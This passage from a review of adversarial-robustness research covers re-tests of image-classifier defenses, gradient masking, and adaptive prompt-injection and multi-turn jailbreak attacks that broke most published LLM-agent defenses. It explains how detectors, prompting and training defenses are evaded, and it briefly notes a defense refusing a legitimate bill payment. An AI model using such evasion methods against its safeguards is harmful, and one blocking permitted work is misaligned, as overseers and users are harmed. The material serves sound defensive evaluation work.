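| Indistinguishable change | A given picture, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given picture, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
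| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Disguising a banned visitor's face while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The standard rules come closest to the first row. People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind an odd border around the picture, and a spammer can design an image from scratch.

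Many papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either would be easier, work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a large change in any *l*ₚ norm.

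An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In a separately signed part of the paper, Goodfellow argues that whether such a defense is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. If attackers are present a fraction *a* of the time, overall accuracy is (1 − *a*) times ordinary accuracy plus *a* times accuracy under attack. One defense was better than no defense only if *a* was at least 7.1%, a figure based on a PGD attack with only ten steps. If a stronger attack halved the defense's advantage under attack, the threshold would rise to about 13%. A weak test can therefore lead a developer to adopt a defense that lowers overall accuracy.

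### Four sets of re-tests

These objections would matter even if every published robust accuracy were correct. Four studies checked whether the figures were correct.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Detectors try to recognize altered pictures and reject them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) picked 13 defenses from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas. One protects speech recognition rather than image classification. *Reliable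 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran a single automatic attack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers.

| Re-test | Defenses | Overall result | Examples, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | Tailored attacks evaded all ten | A detector caught 96% of simple attacks; a tailored attack succeeded 98% of the time |
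| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Six failed completely, one failed partly and two held up | Robust accuracy fell from 46% to 9% and from 33% to 0% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All did worse than claimed | Robust accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%, from 48% to 0% and from 55% to 37% |
| Croce and Hein | Over 50 | All but two did worse than claimed | Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models |

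The defense in the third row, with 48% accuracy, combines several networks and trains them to differ from one another. Its developers had tested it with several attacks, but three of these were almost the same and ran for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they tried each picture three times. They then used a different kind of attack, which starts from a picture the classifier already gets wrong and moves toward the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and to zero when they repeated it. Most of the original 48% was therefore due to testing with so little computing and tuning.

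Other developers had considered a stronger attack and decided it was impractical. One ICLR defense resizes and pads each picture at random. Its developers wrote that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of these choices, and accuracy fell from 33% to 0%. PixelDefend, the defense whose accuracy fell from 46% to 9%, uses a second network to clean up each picture. Its developers had likewise dismissed an attack on the whole system, partly because of the computation it required.

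Testing practice improved between the first study and the third. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Nearly all of the 13 defenses they examined had already been tested with an adaptive attack, but some developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defense.

Even careful developers could choose the wrong target for their attacks. One defense has a separate detector for each possible label. Its developers' attack was designed to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier gives. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to hold, but when they aimed at one label at a time, its robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

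The first three studies don't show how common large errors are. Tramèr and colleagues chose their defenses for variety, and the nine ICLR defenses came from one conference in one year. Croce and Hein's sample is the broadest, and in it the reported robustness was too high for nearly every defense, but usually by no more than 10 points. Croce and Hein's attack may have missed some weaknesses. It was run on four of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly broke two that their tailored attacks broke completely.

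The studies of ICLR defenses and of the 13 later ones tested each defense within the limits its developers had claimed, so they measured weak-attack error. Carlini and Wagner's results are more mixed. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed even against a strong attack that ignored the detector, and this is also weak-attack error. One that had caught 99% of simple attacks caught 81% of strong ones, while wrongly rejecting 28% of other pictures. For the rest of their results, it is less clear what the developers had claimed. Gilmer and colleagues note that many papers on detection don't specify whether the detector has to withstand new attacks or only recognize known ones.

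Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-tested defenses for every ten that proposed them, though one such paper can cover many defenses. Re-testing was also slow. In the ICLR study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking for it. By 2020, the developers of all 13 defenses had released their code or provided it on request. Developers who share their code can make a strong test much less work for others.

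### Gradient masking

Many of these defenses had stopped the standard attack by disrupting the gradients it uses to decide how to change an image, an effect called *gradient masking*. The small changes that fool the classifier still exist, but the attack can no longer use the gradients to find them.

It can happen by accident. A classifier gives every label *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities *q*ᵢ. With the usual loss, the gradient is

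∇*L* = −(1 − *q*ᵧ)∇*z*ᵧ + Σ *q*ᵢ∇*z*ᵢ (summed over the wrong labels)

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, *q*ᵧ is close to 1 and every other *q*ᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 5 points. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the label of any picture, but it reduces the wrong label's probability to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which the 32-bit arithmetic normally used for neural networks rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and measured robustness rises. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published model. Dividing its scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

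Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine ICLR defenses depended on gradient problems built into their designs. They describe three kinds, each with its own remedy:

- *Shattered gradients*: part of the calculation, such as rounding, has no useful slope. The attacker runs the defense normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- *Stochastic gradients*: the defense makes random choices, so a single gradient may be misleading. The attacker averages over many random draws.
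- *Vanishing or exploding gradients*: the calculation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of different variables.

Readers can sometimes spot masking in a paper's own results. If one attacker can do everything another can and more, the first attacker's best attack must be at least as good. If the stronger attacker appears to do worse, the test has missed an attack that the weaker one found. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion".

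Thermometer encoding is a defense that converts each color value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with training on attacked pictures, it had a reported accuracy of 80% against attackers with full access to the model. But accuracy was 67% when the developers tested it on pictures altered to fool a different model. An attacker with full access could have used those pictures too, so the true figure could not be above 67%. Athalye and colleagues got it down to 30%. Training on attacked pictures without the encoding gave about 50%. The combined defense did worse because the developers had used the same weak attack in training and testing, which weakened the defense and inflated its reported accuracy.

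Another warning sign is an impossibly high score. A defense based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier given only that square can be right just 10% of the time. The developers had taken the graph showing this result as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as ε grew.

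A defense can show none of these signs even when its developers have overestimated its robustness, as happened with the defense that used a separate detector for each label.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack as a stronger automatic test to remedy the weakness of existing ones. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with large steps and halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if progress has stopped. The third attack uses gradients differently. The fourth uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone can't stop it.

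One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss with

−(*z*ᵧ − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this fraction, so the trick described above no longer works. With the same search method and number of steps, switching from the usual loss to this one lowered average measured robust accuracy across 43 models from 54.0% to 48.5%.

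Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can evaluate every defense. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it, and AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors. They wrote this in 2020, before AI agents could design attacks on particular defenses. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defense.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made this minimum the standard. By late 2022 it covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each model it lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack. If a tailored attack does better than AutoAttack, the second figure falls, and readers can see how much AutoAttack missed. Few of the language-model benchmarks described earlier provide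 anything comparable.

### Robust within the limit

Two of the nine ICLR defenses withstood the re-tests, and both were forms of adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. In the best-known version, by Madry and colleagues, training looks for the network settings θ that minimize

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

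The program uses PGD to approximate the maximum. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and could not refute the developers' claims. For the other surviving defense, the developers had claimed only 16% at about half that ε, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Both teams of developers had attacked their own models with strong methods before publishing, which helps explain why their figures were modest and held up.

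According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands attack, but it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't generalize to other threat models.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the last problem on Madry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried to break this model within its *l*∞ limit, and none had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background without limit, but not the digit or the pixels around it. Accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, usually within about six tries, and required no knowledge of the model. The original robustness claim was still correct, because it covered only small changes. Concluding from it that the model could classify digits reliably under attack would be a narrow-scope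 error.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm limit is a poor match for real threats, but they consider the small problem a useful exercise. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. This follows if the attacker controls the exact pixels, as someone uploading a video does, because the changes available to them include the tiny ones. It is less certain for someone painting a road sign, who may be unable to make such precise changes.

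There are also scientific reasons to study small changes. Carlini and colleagues mention estimating how a system behaves in the worst case and measuring how far machine vision is from human vision. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to this work, but they want researchers to present it as machine learning rather than security. Solutions have not so far carried over to other threats, although researchers originally hoped they would.

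The narrow rules made it possible to settle disputes. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all 13 defenses before publishing. Twelve teams replied, and all agreed that the attacks worked.

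## Language model defenses re-tested with attacks designed against them

Re-testing a language model defense is harder than re-testing an image classifier, because no attack on text is as dependable as projected gradient descent is on images. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers of language model defenses have mostly tested them with known attack prompts or with a general-purpose attack run with little compute. Their October 2025 study, which reported the 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, also tested attacks on eleven other defenses.

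### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues didn't sample defenses at random. They chose well-known ones that work in different ways:

- *Prompting*: Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers.
- *Training*: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
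- *Detection*: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to block suspicious text.
- *Secret knowledge*: Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON concludes that planted text caused it.

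RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten were tested against prompt injection.

All four kinds of attack try text, score the result and build on the best candidates. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used only one, GCG, and only against RPO. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes a candidate, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It does this in 32 sessions per example, and training then makes it more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well. This attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

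In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier candidates, and a critic model rates each result from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no score would give the search no way to rank candidates until one succeeded. The search can query the target up to 800 times. The fourth kind of attack came from people in a public competition.

Nasr and colleagues consider attackers with full access to a model, attackers who see its output probabilities, and attackers who see only its text. Their search attack on detectors had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often wouldn't have. They also assume attackers have plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day.

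The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand. This was warranted because the reinforcement learning attacker, when used against StruQ, found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but gave no information about the defense.

### What the attacks achieved

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against eight of the defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. Seven of these defenses can be added to any model, so the researchers tried them on several. The eighth, Meta-SecAlign, is a trained version of Llama.

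| Defense | Type | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detection | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Detection | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Detection | 28% | 90% | 56% |
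| PIGuard | Detection | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Meta-SecAlign (own model) | Training | 2% as first reported, 5% here | 96% | – |

The other four defenses were tested with the reinforcement learning attack, which succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as a model with no defense.

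On Gemini, only PIGuard and MELON went from a zero attack success rate on the static test to a high rate under attacks designed against them. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor had barely reduced the static rate, so the static test alone would have shown that they were weak on this model.

Static attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 0% of the time with every defense and also with none, so the static test could not show whether any defense helped. Under the adaptive attack, Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in 80 cases. This doesn't fit the study's conclusion that prompting defenses make a model no more robust, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

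MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run. A search that didn't use this information still succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model, because some of its texts happened to work only in the real run. A search that used full details of the defense succeeded 95% of the time. Earlier tests therefore missed most of MELON's failure on that model because their attacks were too weak, even if the second run is assumed to stay secret.

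### The human competition

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The top scorer won $8,000, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, then watched its reasoning and tool calls. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. A program checked whether each attack had worked, and human judges heard appeals because the program sometimes made mistakes.

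Participants beat every challenge, but most submissions failed. The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defense's strength, because different people may have tried each challenge, and someone with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% succeeded with no defense, but this doesn't mean that Spotlighting helped attackers.

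People and the search attack both tried 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated attacks can't yet replace human experts, but warn that the comparison is uneven. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently, while the search ran once. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one will succeed. Three independent searches with a 69% success rate would reach 97%, although the real gain would be smaller if every search failed on the same scenarios.

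Comparing the search with individual participants removes the advantage the group gets from its size. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison is still rough, because participants spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

### Re-tests by other groups

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues attacked eight defenses for AI agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used two small models, 100 test cases and an attacker with full access to the model and the defense. Every defense let through more than 50% of attacks.

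Their attacks show how adaptation works. To get past a detector, the attacker searches for a string that minimizes

α · *L*_attack + (1 − α) · *L*_detect

*L*_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to use the attacker's tool, and *L*_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to accept the text. The weight α sets the balance between these goals. One detector had caught 61% of the original attacks but caught only 1% of the adapted ones on one model and 10% on the other.

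Zhan and colleagues also separated the effect of adapting an attack to a defense from the effect of optimizing it. On Vicuna-7B, strings optimized against an agent with no defense succeeded 24% of the time when used on an agent with a filter that rejects gibberish. Strings optimized with the filter in mind succeeded 76% of the time. A developer who runs a powerful attack without adapting it to the defense could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

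The defended agents did worse under adaptive attacks than undefended agents did under the original attacks. Because the attacks were different, that doesn't mean the defenses backfired. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how the defenses affected ordinary use. They also tested each defense separately, and a combination might have been harder to beat.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The static figures come from 420 cases, while the adaptive figures come from only 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases. The study also introduces a competing defense, so the researchers had an interest in showing that existing ones fail.

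Static tests can also rank systems wrongly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 web tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5% of tasks against GPT-5.5, 0.6% against Kimi K2 and 2% against Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise its text, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 65% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 5, which had looked the least safe of the three, now had the lowest rate of all seven agents, at 31%. These increases reflect both the attacker's revisions and the larger number of attempts.

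The gap between static and adaptive results is small when the static attack already succeeds often. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks compromised web agents about 92% of the time on average. On one type of agent, they raised the success rate against a defense called SnapGuard from 16% to 81%, but against another, DeAction, only from 70% to 74%.

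### Why one defense gets many numbers

Several groups have tested Meta-SecAlign, and their results range from 0% to 100%. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) planted instructions that take effect only after a later message from the user. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and compared it with older methods, including RL-Hammer. *Claudini* (2026) used attack algorithms that AI agents had developed against other models.

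| Test of Meta-SecAlign | Model size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction that takes effect at once (*Defusing Explosive Prompts*) | 70B | 0% |
| Planted instruction that waits for a later message (*Defusing Explosive Prompts*) | 70B | 12% |
| Three search attacks, one try (*PISmith*) | 8B | 11% to 21% |
| RL-Hammer, one try (*PISmith*) | 8B | 48% |
| PISmith's own attack, one try | 8B | 87% |
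| PISmith's own attack, ten tries | 8B | 100% |
| Best older attack, after tuning (*Claudini*) | 70B | 82% |
| Attacks designed by AI agents (*Claudini*) | 70B | 100% |
| Search with up to 800 queries (Nasr and colleagues) | 70B | 96% |

The PISmith rows are averages over 13 benchmarks, and the other tests used different tasks, so the rows can't all be compared directly. But the three PISmith rows with one try per attack use the same model and benchmarks, so their range of 11% to 87% comes from the choice of attack.

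The 12% has a different cause. By the time the attack takes effect, the planted instruction is already in the conversation, and the newest message is a harmless one from the real user. Meta-SecAlign's training didn't cover that situation, and its developers had said they didn't test attacks spread over several messages. Treating their original 1.9% as a result for delayed attacks would be a narrow-scope error.

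Attack success against PIGuard also varies. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automatic attacker that gets only six rounds of revision and is told only whether each text worked, not which defense is in place. It has to find one text that works for several users' requests. It succeeded against PIGuard 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and under 5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues, with more attempts and more feedback, reached 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

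Attack success also depends on how specific the user's request is. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard 17% of the time when the user spelled out everything the agent should do, and 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. In the second case, planted text can look like ordinary material for the task, which makes it harder to detect. A benchmark's average attack success rate therefore depends on how many vague requests it includes.

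Ending a test early can hide a defense's failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the strongest defenses that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack before they failed. Evaluators who stopped after 200 rounds would probably have reported that these defenses worked.

Differences in software also make results hard to compare. Kurakin and colleagues had trouble comparing their attack with earlier ones because few had reproducible code. One published attack broke two of 80 scenarios, while their own version of an adaptive attack broke six of the same 80 with only 25 queries each. A paper's summary would describe both as adaptive testing.

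### Rules outside the model

The defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke all depend on a model to recognize or ignore planted text. Other defenses assume that an attacker may fool the model, so they limit what the model can do. Progent, for example, turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, and an ordinary program checks each call against the list.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested the defense Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack designed to make the malicious action look like a routine step succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time.

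An attacker who knows the defense can still use the standard attack, so the adaptive attack's lower success rate shows only that this adaptive attack was weak. An attacker who used the more successful of the two attacks in each of the three applications would have had an average success rate of 4.8%. In one of those applications, no attack succeeded even without a defense, which lowers all the averages.

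Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tried one handwritten attack and that they work for a company that builds tools on the same principle. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers call the result consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat, but not proof of it.

There is good reason to expect detectors and fixed rules to differ. An attacker can keep rewording text until it gets past a detector, but a fixed rule means the attacker must still achieve the goal through a permitted action, even after manipulating the model. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers solved that problem by separating commands from user input rather than by improving detection of malicious input.

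Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, make the idea precise. Their defense allows a call to tool *f* only if

*x*ₚ ∈ Adm(π(*f*, *p*)) for every sensitive parameter *p*

For a payment, *p* might be the recipient and *x*ₚ the account number that the agent proposes. The rule π(*f*, *p*), set before the agent reads any outside text, determines which sources may supply that number. Adm is the set of values that appear in those sources. Rewording a planted message won't add an account number to a source that the attacker can't edit. The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a source's identity and that the list of dangerous tools is complete.

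Later re-tests partly support the distinction. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against DRIFT, another defense that restricts tool calls, from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. On a harder benchmark, the *ROPE* study found that AutoDojo raised it from 7.1% to 28.5% with a larger model, Qwen3-235B. DRIFT uses a language model to judge some actions, and an attacker can try to manipulate that model's judgment. The success rate against Progent exceeded 12% on two models. The rate against ROPE stayed close to the 0.2% to 0.3% measured with static attacks, but ROPE's developers ran that test.

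Progent was less effective against a different kind of attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) planted text that gives the agent false beliefs instead of openly giving it new instructions. These attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with Progent and 17.0% with no defense. A list of permitted tools offers little protection when the attacker can succeed by corrupting an action the user asked for.

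CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and tracks where each value came from, held the same attacks to a 1.3% success rate but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. Its developers had reported 77% on AgentDojo under attack, compared with 84% without the defense, so claims about usefulness depend on the benchmark as much as claims about safety do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also describes known gaps in the design, which can miss indirect influences between values and can leak information through repeated attempts after a blocked action.

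Strict rules also block legitimate work. When a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill, ROPE refused because the company's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered. Attacks that need no forbidden action can still succeed. Of the 51 static attacks that beat ROPE, 23 used the agent's reply to the user, and 21 used the content of a message to a recipient the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had let untrusted text supply a sensitive value.

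### Which defenses get re-tested

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defenses they tested, but this result does not show what share of all defenses is breakable, because they did not choose the 12 at random. If they had, it would imply with 95% confidence that their attacks would break at least 78% of all defenses. Instead, they chose well-known defenses, and they left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They reasonably object that these designs suit a limited range of tasks and make agents less useful, but the study still excluded the group most likely to survive.

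Other re-testers also have reasons to choose defenses they can break. Failing to break a defense makes a less interesting paper, and someone proposing a new defense benefits when older ones fail. The re-tests show that low success rates for static attacks are unreliable evidence of robustness across several kinds of defense, but not what share of published claims are badly wrong.

They also say little about what an attack costs. *TRACE* (2026) suggests dividing the average effort per target by the success rate, which gives the cost of one success, and comparing this with the cost when there is no defense. The study by Nasr and colleagues allows a rough calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defense, the search always succeeded, after a median of 13 queries. With PIGuard, it succeeded 71% of the time after a median of 46 queries, and the failures used all 800. Treating the medians as averages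 gives

(0.71 × 46 + 0.29 × 800) / 0.71 ≈ 370 queries per success

PIGuard therefore made a successful attack nearly 30 times as expensive, while Spotlighting made it less than twice as expensive. At the $0.05 per trial assumed earlier, 370 queries cost about $19. That wouldn't stop someone who wants to empty a particular company's account, but it might discourage someone who needs a new attack for every victim. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

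Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one layer among several. Their results for Meta-SecAlign show how large the benefit of stopping such attackers can be. The static attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original Llama model and 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, while the adaptive attack succeeded 100% and 96% of the time. If one attacker in ten adapts and the rest use the static attack, Meta-SecAlign would lower the overall success rate from 41.5% to 14.1%. If everyone adapts, it would lower the rate only from 100% to 96%. The benefit would also shrink if the attackers who adapt share what they find, because others could then reuse it without any skill.

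Some defenders have responded by training against adaptive attackers. *SecPO* (2026) reports that its method reduced the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 92.6% to 9.2% with no loss of usefulness. In the 2026 study with 40 adaptive cases, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the reasoning-based defense. In both cases the developers tested their own defenses, and developers of image defenses often missed attacks that outsiders later found.

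Training on adaptive attacks can also fail if the attacks are too similar. Before settling on their method, the developers of the reasoning-based defense tried adding attacks generated by RL-Hammer to a model's training data. The attacker kept reusing a couple of templates that worked. The trained model got better at resisting similar attacks, but the success rate of one kind of attack it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The developers then rewarded the attacker for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding.

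## The same models tested in one turn and over many turns

Most re-tests of language model defenses gave the attacker more tries, more feedback or more knowledge of the defense. Letting the attacker continue the conversation also makes the attack stronger. Someone using a chatbot can argue with a refusal, ask for more detail or build up to a request gradually, but most published benchmarks test none of this. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 ICML workshop talk, argues that jailbreak research has concentrated on optimized worst-case attacks and mostly ignored the very common adversaries who hold a conversation.

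### Human conversations against four defenses

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared single-turn automated attacks with human attackers who could take as many turns as they liked. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and four defenses applied to the same small Llama 3 model. They ran six automated attacks on three of the defenses with default settings. Experienced human attackers then attacked through a chat interface, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. If an attempt only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected it, another person started from scratch.

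| Defense | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks pooled | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' own test) | – | 70.4% |

In the pooled figure, a request counts as broken if any of the six automated attacks succeeded. Human attackers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this figure on the three open defenses. The two CYGNET figures are not directly comparable, because CYGNET's developers ran the automated tests and may have used a different system prompt.

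About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. That doesn't show the extra turns were necessary, because nobody asked the attackers to try to succeed in one. If a person got a refusal, reworded the request and succeeded, the attack would count as multi-turn, even though the same wording might have worked as an opening message.

The human and automated attacks also differed in more than the number of turns. The people had a time limit but no limit on queries, could choose among three randomness settings, and sometimes had a colleague take over. In a survey afterward, they described learning how each defense behaved and changing their tactics to suit it. But two of the automated attacks could use the model's internals, which the people couldn't see. Li, Han and colleagues list many of these differences and warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

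The checking procedures differed too, but this probably didn't inflate the human results. GPT-4o did the final check on human successes and rejected 6% to 12% of those that reviewers had approved.

In a further experiment, the researchers used 43 questions to attack a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. Their attackers had no biosecurity expertise and struggled to succeed in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the 30-minute limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The human attackers then beat the pooled automated attacks by 25.6 points. The study shows that these defenses were much weaker than the automated tests suggested, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from conversation.

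Li, Han and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). They removed the models' replies and some sensitive material.

### What an extra turn adds

An extra turn gives the attacker another try, information about how the model responded, and a conversation history that may make the next request seem more acceptable. Only the history requires continuing the same conversation, since an attacker who starts a new conversation each time can also retry and learn from earlier replies, as HarmBench's PAIR attack does.

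The extra tries alone could explain some large differences. *AutoAdv* (2025) used one automated attacker throughout and reports a success rate of 35% in a single turn and 86% over five turns. If the single-turn attack had an independent 35% chance of success each time, five separate tries would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 88% of the time.

In practice, repeated attempts at the same request are not independent, so repetition would probably achieve less than this. But without a test of five fresh single-turn attempts, we can't conclude from the 86% that conversation helped.

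A 2026 review of multi-turn jailbreaks, also called *SoK* like the fuzzing paper mentioned earlier, includes a better-controlled experiment. One attacker made a harmful request once. Another repeated it with small changes whenever the model refused. A third held a conversation of similar length that began with safe, related topics and gradually became more sensitive.

| Model | One request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
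|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added only two to six points, while escalation added at least 35 more. Length alone therefore doesn't make a conversation dangerous. But the repeating attacker was weak, since it made only minor changes. A single-turn attacker that rewrote its prompt thoroughly after every refusal might have closed some of the gap.

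The review's other experiment gives weaker support. On seven models, it compared questions that steadily escalated with questions that stayed mild and with questions in random order. Steady escalation never did worse than either alternative, but it beat both on only four models and tied with one of them on the other three.

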